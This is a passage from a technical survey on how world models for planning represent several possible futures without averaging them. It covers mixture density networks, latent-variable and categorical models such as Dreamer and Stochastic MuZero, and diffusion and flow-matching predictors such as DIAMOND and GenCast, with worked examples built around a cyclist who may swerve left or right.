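Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, describe this as mode collapse, in which one component covers several real outcomes. Their method rescales each component's update. For the mean, this amounts to multiplying the usual gradient by σₖ²/πₖ, so wide components and those with little weight still move at a useful speed. Training converged up to ten times faster with almost no extra computation. In a test with two clusters of points, the new method separated the clusters that ordinary training had merged.

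*Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (2019) found that mode collapse persisted in predictions of future positions even with the usual regularisation. To address this, it uses one network to propose a set of possible futures and a second to fit a mixture to them.

Huang's remedy is a small penalty on any component whose average responsibility falls below a threshold. The average covers many situations, so the model can still use a single component when the outcome is clear. But the penalty doesn't apply to duplicates, because two identical components share the responsibility and both stay above the threshold. It also doesn't guarantee that the model will learn rare outcomes.

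### Variances that shrink to nothing

A component can also become too narrow. If every recorded cyclist is at exactly −2 or +2, reducing the standard deviations from 0.2 to 0.02 lowers the loss from 0.00 to −2.30, and the loss keeps falling without limit as the standard deviations approach zero. In a real dataset, a component can lower the training loss in the same way by narrowing around a single recorded example, which doesn't help the model predict new situations.

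The simplest remedy is a minimum standard deviation, which *MDN-VJEPA* enforces by adding a fixed positive number to the standard deviation the network outputs. Ha and Schmidhuber instead guarded against overfitting by randomizing the encodings. Their encoder describes each frame by a mean and a spread, and they drew a new encoding from these for every training batch, so the network never trained on exactly the same numbers twice.

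### Choosing the number of components

The developer has to set the number of components before training. With too few, at least one component must cover several outcomes and average them. Bishop advises using at least as many components as the largest number of branches. He found that extra ones did little harm, since the network can give them almost no weight or make them duplicate others. On a problem with three branches, he got nearly identical results with three and five components. Huang warns that many extra components make training harder.

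A developer can check how many components a trained model uses by computing the effective number of components, exp(−Σₖ πₖ log πₖ), from its weights πₖ. This is 1.1 for weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 2.4 for weights of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06. Two copies of the same prediction still count as two, so *Branch-JEPA* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also measures the probability that two random draws from the predictions land close together. The inverse of that probability is 1 if all the predictions are duplicates.

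### Independence within a component

Most of these models treat the numbers in a state as independent within each component. The choice of component still links the numbers, because one draw sets all their means. A mixture could therefore represent the prize lights in Go-Right, with one component for "all on" and others for the other patterns that occur.

The model loses the correlations between smaller variations within each outcome. A cyclist who swerves left faster than average will also be further along the road, but a component with independent dimensions samples her speed and position separately. A mixture with enough small Gaussian components can approximate this correlation, but doing so takes a lot of computation in a large latent space.

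The alternative is to model the correlations directly. A full covariance matrix for 64 numbers has 2,080 distinct entries. *MDN-VJEPA* offers a form with fewer parameters, Σₖ = Dₖ + UₖUₖᵀ, where Dₖ holds a separate variance for each number and Uₖ has a few columns that describe the main correlations. With four columns, this form has 64 + 4 × 64 = 320 parameters.

### Branches that multiply

A model that predicts one step at a time selects a component at every step. With five components, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible sequences after 12 steps. The planner cannot evaluate them all. It can sample some, as Ha and Schmidhuber's simulation does, but it will probably miss a rare sequence unless it draws many samples.

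Choosing one component for the whole trajectory keeps the number of branches fixed but limits what the model can represent. If the cyclist may go left or right at each of three obstacles, there are eight possible routes, and the model needs a component for each. Discrete codes, which the next section covers, can represent many such combinations with a few variables.

For longer rollouts, Huang trained a one-step model alongside the whole-trajectory model and penalised differences between the distributions that the two predicted for the same future moment. In the robot task, this reduced the disagreement by 22%. But the whole-trajectory model's average error in the probability of each branch rose from 1.6 to 5.4 percentage points.

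### A few explicit futures in driving

This approach works well for predicting where other vehicles will go. The output is small, usually a series of positions over the next few seconds, and the road layout leaves only a few likely manoeuvres, so a model can predict a short list of complete trajectories with a probability for each. For example, MultiPath assigns probabilities to a set of reference trajectories and predicts the uncertainty around each, while CoverNet selects from a discrete set of trajectories.

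Song and colleagues applied the same idea to latent world models. Their predictor outputs six latent vectors with weights, and a decoder turns each vector into a separate trajectory, so the model never averages them. Unlike a Gaussian component, each prediction has no spread.

Song and colleagues compared several ways to train the model. The most common one updates only the prediction closest to what happened. In the cyclist example, one prediction would be trained on cyclists who went left and another on those who went right. This separates the outcomes, but a prediction that is never the closest never improves. The method they favour scores all six predictions and their weights together, giving a better score when the predictions are close to the real outcome and when they are spread out.

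The evaluation used 24,988 scenes from Argoverse 2, a collection of real driving recordings, that were kept out of training and model selection. The model received five seconds of movement and a local map and predicted the next six seconds. Scoring the full set of predictions improved the accuracy of the predicted distribution by about 6% over methods that matched outcomes to individual predictions. On average, the six predictions amounted to 5.4 distinct ones. Branching in the latent space kept 10% more distinct futures than a version with the same number of parameters that predicted one latent vector and branched only in the decoder. It also gave better probabilities for whether a vehicle would stop, go straight or turn.

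These are measures of prediction, so they don't show how much better a car would drive or whether a component should have its own spread. In a separate maze test with teleporters, Song and colleagues' model had a verified route available in 19.2% of cases, compared with 3.9% for a mixture density network. In Huang's robot task, Gaussian components led to far fewer collisions than single trajectories. Single trajectories can represent sharply separated outcomes without placing any probability between them, whereas Gaussian components help when small deviations within a branch can cause an accident.

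## Latent variables and discrete outcome codes

A latent-variable model produces candidate futures one at a time, whereas a mixture density network outputs them all at once. The model receives an extra random input, z, which stands for whatever the past does not determine, and turns each value of z into one future. For the cyclist, z could be the side she takes. Given both the past and z, only one outcome remains, so even a network trained with squared error predicts that outcome instead of an average of several.

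The model's overall prediction is still a mixture, with one component for each value of z:

p(x | past) = Σ_z p(z | past) p(x | past, z).

If z is continuous, the sum becomes an integral. Latent variables are useful because a few of them can describe many futures. For example, three two-valued variables cover all eight routes past three obstacles.

### The variational objective

Recordings show where the cyclist went but aren't labelled with values of z. Training therefore uses an encoder, a network that takes the past and the outcome x and outputs a distribution q(z | past, x), the posterior, over the values of z that could explain x. When the agent plans, the outcome hasn't happened yet, so the model draws z from the prior p(z | past) instead. A decoder then turns the past and z into a prediction.

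The training objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the real outcome:

log p(x | past) ≥ E_q[log p(x | past, z)] − KL(q(z | past, x) ‖ p(z | past)).

The expectation measures how well the decoder reconstructs the outcome from a z drawn from the posterior. If the decoder outputs a Gaussian of fixed width, this term is squared error again, apart from constants. The KL divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior. Without this penalty, the encoder could copy the whole outcome into z. Reconstruction would be perfect in training, but the decoder would not have learned to decode a z drawn from the prior. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) describes combining a reconstruction term with a KL penalty as the usual way to train modern world models.

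Suppose z has two values for the cyclist, each with a prior probability of one half, and the decoder predicts −2 m or +2 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The reconstruction term is −0.69 nats. The posterior puts all its probability on the correct side, so the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The total loss is about 0.00, the same as for the two-component mixture. If the model doesn't use z, the KL divergence is zero, but the lowest loss it can reach is the single Gaussian's 2.11 nats. Using z adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence and lowers the reconstruction term by 2.80 nats.

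The KL term also trains the prior to match the probability of each outcome. If the cyclist goes left 70% of the time, a prior of 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the average penalty to 0.61 nats. If the prior were fixed at 0.5 for each of the two codes, the penalty would stay at 0.69 nats, and the model would sample "left" too rarely.

### Video models that sample

Video researchers applied this objective in SV2P (Stochastic Variational Video Prediction) and then in SVG (Stochastic Video Generation), which also learns its prior. *Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared both with a new model, SAVP, on videos of a robot arm that moves at random and pushes objects around a table. Each model received two frames and predicted the following ones. SV2P's predictions blurred immediately. SVG's were sharper but smeared objects that the arm touched, such as a jar.

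Some blur remains because z doesn't capture everything. It may specify where the arm goes but not how the jar tips when the arm hits it. Several outcomes are then possible for one value of z, and a loss that scores each pixel separately trains the decoder to average them. The KL penalty makes such omissions likely, because encoding a detail lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty. A small jar covers few pixels, so encoding its motion reduces the reconstruction error only a little.

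SAVP adds adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real videos from generated ones while the video model learns to fool it. The discriminator evaluates all the pixels together, so it can easily recognise a half-faded jar as fake. But a model can also fool it by producing one convincing future every time, whatever the value of z, and adversarial losses are hard to tune. SAVP therefore keeps the reconstruction and KL terms, which encourage the model to use z. Its discriminators evaluate videos made with z from the posterior and with z from the prior. Using the prior trains the decoder on random draws, which variational training alone never does.

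SAVP combines a variational objective with an adversarial loss. Human judges saw pairs of one real and one generated video and tried to pick the generated one. On the robot videos, a version with only the adversarial loss fooled them most often, but its predictions varied least. SAVP's realism was about halfway between that version and one with only the variational objective, and its predictions varied much more than the adversarial version's. On videos of people walking, running and waving, SAVP was the most realistic.

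Lee and colleagues also checked for variety by averaging 100 predictions for the same clip. The robot arm moves at random, so it should fade from the average as the predictions diverge. The arm faded for SAVP and the variational version, but the adversarial version produced nearly the same motion each time.

On the robot videos, SV2P had the best peak signal-to-noise ratio even though its frames were blurred, so conventional scores would have favoured the wrong model. The comparison measures video quality, so it doesn't show which model would help a robot plan. SAVP had failures that could mislead a planner, including one prediction in which the arm vanished.

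### Memory and chance in PlaNet and Dreamer

PlaNet, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2018, used latent variables to plan from camera images. Its recurrent state-space model (RSSM) became the basis of the Dreamer agents. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), which applies the model to driving, writes one step as

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

prior: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

posterior: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, eₜ),

where aₜ₋₁ is the last action and eₜ is the encoded observation. The deterministic part, hₜ, is a memory of what has happened so far. The random part, zₜ, represents what the memory cannot predict.

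As the cyclist approaches the branch, the prior gives each side a probability of one half. In a rollout, the model samples one side, say left, and the recurrent network f adds this to its memory. The model can then keep her on the left at the next step, so she need not jump between sides even though the model makes a new random draw at each step.

Hafner and colleagues tested each part of the model by removing it. When they removed the deterministic part, the model had to carry all information about the past through random samples, and PlaNet performed worse. The agent did not learn the tasks when they removed the random part. The researchers suggested that the tasks look random to an agent that can't see the full starting state, but also that noise may make plans more robust. The result therefore supports including a random part, but it doesn't show that the purely deterministic model failed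 because it averaged futures.

Good results in training can be misleading, because the posterior uses the current observation. During planning the model has only the prior, a difference that *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) calls critical for its driving model. To test the model as the planner uses it, a developer can give it only the start of a recording and compare rollouts from the prior with what happened next.

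Sampling does not guarantee that these rollouts cover the real futures. *Biased Dreams* (2026) found that in every control task it examined, imagined rollouts drifted towards attractors, which are regions of the latent space that draw in many trajectories. This happened whether the random part was Gaussian or categorical.

Developers can also reintroduce the average when they combine samples. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) draws 500 rollouts from DreamerV3 and averages their latent vectors at each step, as one of three measures of the model's accuracy. This average is useful for evaluation, but a planner that used it would again be mixing incompatible futures. Another of the three measures uses the rollout closest to what really happened, which a planner can't identify in advance.

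### Why later models use categories

PlaNet and the first Dreamer draw z from a Gaussian. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 use categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the distribution of z as a design choice, since the rest of the RSSM works with either.

A Gaussian prior has only one peak. The decoder can still produce two outcomes from it, for example by mapping negative values of z to the left and positive ones to the right. But a neural network's output normally changes continuously with its input, so some values near zero must put the cyclist between the two sides, where the branch is. Training can make these values rare if the switch becomes very steep. A categorical variable has no values in between, and its probabilities can be 0.5 for left and 0.5 for right.

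*Discrete Codebook World Models* (2025) suggests that categories may help because they can represent several modes, but also because learning in discrete spaces may be more efficient and training by classification takes uncertainty into account. Better benchmark scores with categories therefore don't prove that the model was averaging futures without them.

Categories complicate training because a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the chosen category unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The common solution is the straight-through estimator, which uses the chosen category to make a prediction but computes the gradient as if the encoder's continuous output had been used instead.

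Models usually combine many categorical variables, and the prior samples each separately given hₜ. If one variable describes the cyclist's position and another the direction she is facing, the model can wrongly combine "on the left" with "facing right". The same fault affected the separately sampled prize lights in Go-Right. The encoder can avoid it by storing linked facts in the same variable, or the prior can avoid it by sampling the variables in sequence, each conditioned on the earlier ones.

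By 2026, models with categorical latents no longer had to be recurrent or to reconstruct images. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) tests four such models. DreamerV3 is recurrent and reconstructs pixels. R2-Dreamer is also recurrent but learns without reconstruction. EMERALD and OC-STORM predict their latents with transformers.

### Searching over replies in chess

Discrete outcomes also suit tree search, which needs a countable set of branches. Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this with chess in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*. They treated the opponent as part of the environment, so the agent could see the board after each reply but could not list the opponent's possible moves. The game then looked random to the agent, because the same move could lead to many positions.

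Ozair and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, an encoder compressed each new position into a discrete code, and a decoder reconstructed the position from the code and the earlier positions and moves. Because the decoder already had this history, the code only needed to contain information about the opponent's reply. The code was produced by vector quantisation, which replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a list of vectors called a codebook. The model used two codebooks, so each code was a pair of entries.

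They then trained a second network to predict what happens along a sequence of alternating moves and codes. After each code, it predicts the agent's next move and the value of the position. After each move, it predicts the probability of each code and the value of having made that move.

The search alternates in the same way. At an action node, it weighs the estimated value of each move against how little it has explored that move. At a chance node, it selects the code k with the highest

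Q̂(k) + P(k)U(k),

where P(k) is the predicted probability of the code and U(k) is an exploration bonus that shrinks with each visit. The developer chooses Q̂ to match the environment. Setting it to zero makes the search follow the predicted probabilities. Setting it to minus the agent's value makes the search concentrate on the replies that hurt the agent most, which suits chess.

When Q̂ is zero, the search in effect picks the code with the largest P(k)/(N(k) + 1), where N(k) is the number of earlier visits to code k. If two codes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the first gets seven of the first ten visits and the second gets three. The appendix to *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* reports that this works better than random draws, which would often give a different split.

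Ozair and colleagues trained the agents on about 3.5 million human games and tested them against the chess program Stockfish. A MuZero agent that did not see the opponent's moves played much worse than one that did. More search made the weaker agent play even worse, and training it for three times as long didn't help. The agent that searched over codes played as well as the MuZero agent that saw both sides' moves. They attribute the weaker agent's failure to unmodelled randomness. The confusion in AvoidFuzzyBear may also contribute, since a recorded player makes a winning follow-up only after the opponent has allowed it.

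The agent played worse when its search followed the predicted probabilities than when it assumed the worst replies, and more search did not help. The model had learned to predict human players of widely varying strength, but the agent's opponent, Stockfish, played differently. Even with a good model of the recorded replies, a planner can therefore choose badly against a different opponent. But outside adversarial games, assuming the worst can make a planner too cautious. A car that always expected the cyclist to swerve into its path would never overtake her, even if she swerved only once in a million times.

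Ozair and colleagues also tested prediction in DeepMind Lab, a 3D maze seen in first person. They gave each model 16 frames, drew 1,000 possible continuations and scored the closest one. A network trained on squared error did much worse than every latent-variable model because it predicted the mean. The discrete model did well at both reconstruction and long-range prediction, while the Gaussian versions got better at one only by getting worse at the other. This test did not involve planning, and its best-of-1,000 score measures recall but not precision.

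### Stochastic MuZero

Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2022) added chance codes to MuZero in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*. Their system, Stochastic MuZero, splits each transition into the effect of the agent's action, followed by the effect of chance. The state between the two is called an afterstate. In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls the dice.

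Guei (2023), in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, describes the model as five functions. The search uses them as follows:

1. A representation function turns the observations so far into a latent state.
2. A prediction function estimates the value of that state and the probability that each action is worth choosing.
3. Once the search selects an action, an afterstate function computes the latent afterstate.
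4. Another prediction function estimates the afterstate's value and the probability of each chance code.
5. The search samples a code, and a dynamics function computes the next latent state and the reward from the afterstate and the code.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat from the new state. For the car behind the cyclist, the action might be to pull out. The afterstate would have the car in the other lane before the cyclist swerves, and the code would represent whether she swerves left or right.

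During training, an encoder reads the observation that actually followed and picks a code for it. The model adds three terms to MuZero's loss for each step:

ℓ(G, Q) + ℓ(c, σ) + β‖c − cᵉ‖².

The first loss term trains the afterstate's value Q towards a target G, and the second trains the predicted probabilities σ towards the chosen code c. The third, weighted by β, keeps the encoder's raw output cᵉ close to that code. There is no decoder to reconstruct the observation, so the codes only need to help the model predict rewards, values and actions. The motion of leaves would not help with any of these, so training does little to make the encoder represent it.

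The game 2048 is a simple test of this design. The player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to merge equal ones, and after each slide a new tile appears in a random empty cell, a 2 with 90% probability and a 4 otherwise. Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed MuZero, according to Julian Schrittwieser's blog post on the work, also called *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022). Its average score was about 510,000. Guei's program reached 625,377 using tables of tile patterns and a search with the game's true probabilities. A learned model is therefore most useful when nobody can supply the rules. However, Guei's tables needed more training data. After about 10 billion positions, such tables scored below 240,000, while a more efficient variant of Stochastic MuZero scored about 360,000.

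In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat the Grandmaster setting of GNUbg, a strong conventional program, while searching far fewer positions. It also played better with more search, unlike the chess agent with the deterministic model. In Go, which has no chance events and so doesn't need a stochastic model, it matched MuZero.

The codes the model learned also fit the role of chance in each game. It put all the probability on a single code in Go and used 21 codes in backgammon, which is the number of distinct rolls of two dice. The count alone doesn't prove that each code stands for one roll. A developer could also check whether the codes' probabilities match those of the rolls, which are 1/36 for each of the six doubles and 1/18 for each of the other 15.

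### When the model ignores z

In a failure called posterior collapse, the model stops using z and becomes deterministic again. The objective itself can cause this. If the developer fixes the decoder's standard deviation for the cyclist at 3 m, predicting the average position instead of the correct side adds only 4/(2 × 9) = 0.22 nats to the loss. Encoding the side adds 0.69 nats, so the model with the lowest loss doesn't encode it and predicts 0.

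A narrower decoder or a smaller weight on the KL term encourages the model to use z. Ozair and colleagues instead set a target reconstruction error for their Gaussian models and minimised the KL divergence subject to that target. This forces a model to use z if it cannot meet the target otherwise.

*Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) checks for collapse by tracking the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior during training. If it falls to zero, the two distributions are identical and z carries no information about the outcome. The paper also checks how changing z affects the predicted movement. Sampling z from the prior produced different but anatomically possible movements, while fixing z at its mean produced a single coherent one.

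A KL divergence above zero shows that z carries some information, but that information may be irrelevant to the task. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) trained a model like DreamerV3 on data that combined a few slowly changing quantities with a distracting signal that varied much more. If the part of the network that had to output those quantities received both h and z, it could get them from h, while z could be filled with the distracting signal. Similarly, z could describe the leaves while the model averages the cyclist's possible futures. A developer should therefore check whether changing z changes the outcomes that affect the plan.

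*World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) found a related collapse in a video model whose latent describes an action inferred from a clip. In one test, the latent came either from a clip of a moving robot arm or from a still version that repeated the clip's first frame. Early in training, the model predicted that the arm would reach for a cup in both cases. Training on matched pairs fixed this. The two examples in each pair started from the same frame but had different latents, so the model could not predict both correctly without using the latent. After 2,000 steps, the still latent produced a still video, and after 13,000 steps both latents produced the right motion.

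### Too few codes and too many branches

A model also fails if it has too few codes for the outcomes that matter. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) specifies a codebook of 32 codes for all the experiments. This is enough for the 21 rolls in backgammon and for the 30 possible outcomes in 2048, where one of two kinds of tile appears in one of at most 15 empty cells. With only 16 codes, some backgammon rolls would have to share a code. The dynamics function would then receive the same input for different rolls and predict an average of their results.

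More codes can make the search tree wider. In backgammon, with about 20 legal moves and 21 rolls, a search over three moves and the two rolls between them has 20 × 21 × 20 × 21 × 20, or about 3.5 million, final positions. Without dice it would have 8,000. GNUbg evaluates several million positions per move in this way. Stochastic MuZero uses 1,600 simulations and samples the chance codes instead of trying all of them. If it spread these simulations evenly over the first move and roll, each combination would get fewer than four. More codes can therefore make the search shallower, though the value and policy networks compensate by directing most simulations to promising moves.

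Sampling can miss rare outcomes. If an action immediately leads to disaster one time in 1,000, a search that simulates the action 800 times has a 45% chance of never sampling that outcome. The afterstate's predicted value may still reflect the risk, but only if the training data contained enough such disasters.

Guei found that more search during training could also worsen results. He combined Stochastic MuZero with Gumbel MuZero, a variant designed to learn from very few simulations. In 2048, training with two to four simulations per move gave better results than training with 16 or 50. Guei suspects that the game's randomness is responsible but did not establish the cause. The combined program averaged a score of 394,645 with three simulations per move in training and 50 in play.

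Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle*, used a closely related program to measure the difficulty of a puzzle in which the player fits random blocks into a grid. The agent averaged 6,544 points out of a possible 6,750 when it could choose among three blocks each turn, but only 39 when it had one block available. Showing the agent which blocks would come next generally raised its scores.

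## Diffusion and flow matching

Diffusion models generate sharp images and videos, although they usually train on squared error, the loss that makes other predictors blur. Those predictors average all the futures that fit the past. In training, a diffusion model also receives a noisy copy of the future it has to predict, so it averages only the futures that fit both the past and the copy. If the copy is nearly clean, only one future fits, and the prediction is sharp. At planning time there is no real future to copy, so the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps.

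### From noise to one outcome

To train such a model, a developer takes a recorded outcome y, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to get x, and trains a network, the denoiser D(x, s), to recover y from x. In a world model, the denoiser also receives the past observations and the action. The noise level s varies across examples, from almost nothing to far more than the variation in the data.

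Take the cyclist, who ends up at −2 m or +2 m with equal probability. Given a noisy position x, the odds that she is on the right are exp(4x/s²) to 1. The denoiser that minimises squared error returns the average of −2 and +2 weighted by these odds, which simplifies to

D(x, s) = 2 tanh(2x/s²).

Suppose the noisy position is 1 m. If s is 10, noise could have moved her there from either side with almost equal probability, so the denoiser returns 0.04 m, which is still a useless average of the two sides. If s is 1, she is very probably on the right, so it returns 1.93 m.

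The same pattern appears in images. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) calculated the ideal denoiser for a collection of small photographs, and its output approached the average of the whole collection as the noise increased.

To generate a sample, the model draws a random x at a high noise level and lowers the level in steps. To go from level s to a lower level s′, it moves x part of the way towards the denoiser's output:

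x′ = D(x, s) + (s′/s)(x − D(x, s)).

Here is the calculation for a random draw of 6 m at s = 10, with three steps.

| Noise level s | Position x (m) | Denoiser output (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.00 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.97 |
| 0 | 1.97 | |

A single step from 10 to 0 would have returned the first denoiser output, 0.24 m, which puts the cyclist in the branch. The three smaller steps end at 1.97 m, close to a real outcome. A first draw of −6 m would have ended at −1.97 m. The starting noise therefore determines which side the cyclist ends up on, and half the draws end on each side.

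With these three steps, a sample can still end up between the two sides if the first draw is close to zero. About 11% of draws finish within 1 m of the middle of the lane, compared with over 99% with a single step. More steps reduce this share further.

### The velocity target in flow matching

Flow matching is a closely related method. It joins a noise sample x₀ to a real outcome x₁ by a straight line,

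x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean outcome). The network receives x_τ and τ and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, again with squared error. To generate a sample, the model starts from noise and repeatedly adds the predicted velocity multiplied by a small step size.

Many pairs of noise and outcome pass through the same point x_τ, so the network learns their average velocity. The denoiser calculation still applies, because dividing x_τ by τ gives the clean outcome plus noise of level (1 − τ)/τ. Halfway along the line, this level is 1, and it is usually clear which side the cyclist is on. At τ = 0, x_τ is pure noise and contains no information about her side. Her average position is 0, so the average velocity is −x₀, and one full step from any starting noise x₀ leads to x₀ − x₀ = 0. Frans, Hafner and colleagues (2024) point out in *One Step Diffusion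 via Shortcut Models* that this happens even if the network has reached the minimum of its loss, so more training would not make a single step work.

### Boxers in DIAMOND

In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) were the first to train an agent online inside a diffusion world model. Their system, DIAMOND, predicts the next frame of an Atari game from the last four frames and actions. The agent learns from these predicted frames and plays the real game only to collect data for the model.

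In the game Boxing, the agent controls a white boxer against a black opponent. With one denoising step, the white boxer was sharp because the model receives the agent's action, but the black boxer was blurred. With several steps, both were sharp. Alonso and colleagues used three steps in all their main experiments.

Agents trained with one step also scored lower on average. In Boxing the score fell from 86.9 to 41.9, and the average over ten games fell from 3.05 to 1.96, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Averaging can't explain all of this, because the score in Breakout also fell, from 132.5 to 50.8, although Alonso and colleagues describe that game's transitions as deterministic and found one step accurate enough there. In Asterix, the one-step agent scored almost twice as much as the three-step agent. The one-step results come from only one run per game, and the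 comparison favours three steps because it uses the ten games in which the three-step agent had done best. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of averaging than the blurred boxer.

DIAMOND follows the formulation of Karras and colleagues rather than the older DDPM, in which the network predicts the noise. When the noise dominates, a DDPM network can predict it well by copying its input, so it learns little about the image, and the first sampling steps are poor. In the newer formulation, the network's target is close to the clean image at high noise levels and close to the noise at low ones. Alonso and colleagues compared the two on Breakout in rollouts of 1,000 frames. DDPM drifted further from the real game with ten sampling steps than the newer formulation with one.

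On Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows about two hours of play in each, DIAMOND averaged 1.46 on the same human scale, compared with 1.10 for DreamerV3. DIAMOND's score was then the best for an agent trained entirely in a world model, but a few games raised its average. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 0.64, the same as that of STORM, an earlier agent. Alonso and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to getting small visual details right. IRIS, an earlier world model that turns images into discrete codes, sometimes drew an enemy as a reward in one frame and as an enemy again in the next. Avoiding such mistakes helps an agent, but they have little to do with averaging incompatible futures.

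Larger models have since used the same approach. Alonso and colleagues built a 381-million-parameter version of DIAMOND for the shooting game Counter-Strike, compared with 4 million parameters for Atari. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4, a two-billion-parameter world model of Minecraft that uses flow matching in a latent space.

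### Flow matching on pretrained features

Along with the bouncing-shapes test described earlier, Porcher and colleagues introduced FlowWM, a model designed to sample several futures in the feature space of DINOv3, a pretrained image encoder. Most video generators work in a more compressed space trained to reproduce pixels. Porcher and colleagues argue that such a space loses information about objects and distances that a planner needs. But DINOv3 describes each patch of an image with 384 numbers, compared with 16 in the compressed space they tested, and standard diffusion designs work poorly with that many numbers per patch.

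One of the three main changes was to widen the last part of the network to 1,024 units, more than the 384 numbers it predicts. Narrow versions did much worse, and adding layers did not help.

They also trained more often at high noise levels. This matters because in a large feature space, the sample settles on one future while each feature is still very noisy, so the network must be accurate at those levels. If 100 features all record the cyclist's side, each with independent noise of level 10, their average has noise of level 1. The denoiser can then identify her side at a noise level that would hide it in a single feature.

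The third change uses the denoised average directly. From any point on the line, one long step gives an estimate of the final outcome,

x̃₁ = x_τ + (1 − τ)v,

where v is the predicted velocity. Porcher and colleagues add a loss that compares how this estimate changes from frame to frame with how the real features change. This doesn't conflict with flow matching, because both losses are squared errors and the same averages minimise them.

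Another added loss comes from running an object detector on the estimate, and here the averaging does cause trouble. At high noise levels, the estimate is a blend of several futures, so the loss penalises the network for a blur that is correct at that stage. Detection accuracy was 12.4 when Porcher and colleagues weighted this loss by τ, and 20.9 when they weighted it by τ¹⁵, which almost removes the loss except near the end of sampling.

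On the bouncing shapes, FlowWM's precision error was 4.35 and its recall error 4.28, far below those of the deterministic models. An earlier diffusion model that used the same features had errors of 14.5 and 14.3, so most of FlowWM's improvement came from its design rather than from the use of diffusion alone.

Porcher and colleagues then tested the models on real driving videos from the Waymo dataset. Each model received four frames and predicted the next twelve, or 1.2 seconds. They measured detection accuracy for large vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the predicted features.

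| Model | Detection accuracy | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 14.5 | 0.12 |
| Deterministic, same architecture as FlowWM | 15.2 | 0.11 |
| Earlier diffusion model, same features | 16.5 | 0.102 |
| Generative model in compressed space | 17.5 | 0.10 |
| FlowWM | 20.9 | 0.078 |
| Real future features | 65.1 | 0.043 |

The detection figures use the best of three samples, which gives a deterministic model no benefit. FlowWM was also trained with an extra loss from the detector, but it scored 20.1 without that loss, so the detector explains little of its lead. Even FlowWM's score was far from the score for the real future, though no model could reach that score in every scene if the future is uncertain.

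FlowWM does not yet take actions as input, and nobody has planned with it. Its results show that flow matching can keep futures separate in the kind of feature space that DINO-WM uses, but not that this leads to better actions.

### A weather ensemble from repeated draws

GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, uses diffusion to forecast the weather. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, trained it on 40 years of reconstructed global weather. It produces a forecast as follows:

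1. The model receives the weather now and 12 hours ago.
2. It draws random noise over the whole globe.
3. A solver removes the noise in 20 steps, which take 39 calls to the denoiser. The result is the change in the weather over the next 12 hours.
4. The model adds this change to the present weather to get the next state. (It predicts rainfall directly instead.)
5. It repeats the process from the new state, with fresh noise, until it has covered 15 days.

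Repeating this process with different noise gives another ensemble member. Each member is one possible course of the weather, and its fine detail matches that of real weather even after 15 days. The average of 50 members is blurred, as it should be.

Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on the weather of 2019. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. Its ensembles were about as well calibrated as those of ENS, with a spread close to the size of their errors. When the researchers averaged the positions of tropical cyclones over each ensemble, GenCast's forecasts one to four days ahead were about as accurate as ENS forecasts made 12 hours later. They left rainfall out of the main results because they did not trust their rainfall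 data.

To find out how much diffusion contributed, GenCast's developers trained a deterministic model with the same architecture and made ensembles by adding noise to its starting weather. These ensembles matched or beat ENS on 82% of the combinations, so the architecture and data account for part of GenCast's success. But GenCast beat the deterministic model's ensembles on 99% of the combinations. The forecasts in those ensembles were blurred, and their spread was too small for their errors.

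Sampling also corrects a bias that averaging causes. Suppose the wind is equally likely to blow east or west at 10 m/s. The average wind vector is zero, so a model that predicts this average forecasts calm, although the wind speed will be 10 m/s either way. *GenCast*, in an earlier version (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), found that GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low on average, while GenCast's had almost no bias.

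### Network calls and drift

A 15-day GenCast forecast takes 30 × 39 = 1,170 calls to the denoiser, and an ensemble of 50 takes 58,500. Each forecast takes about eight minutes on one of Google's AI chips, and the members can run in parallel, which is fast enough for weather forecasting. One way to reduce the computation is to start from a deterministic model's forecast. In *ArchesWeatherGen*, Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2026) use flow matching to turn such a forecast into samples of realistic weather. They report better results than ENS on all the main variables of a standard benchmark, with reduced computation. The next section compares GenCast with FGN, a later model that trains directly on CRPS.

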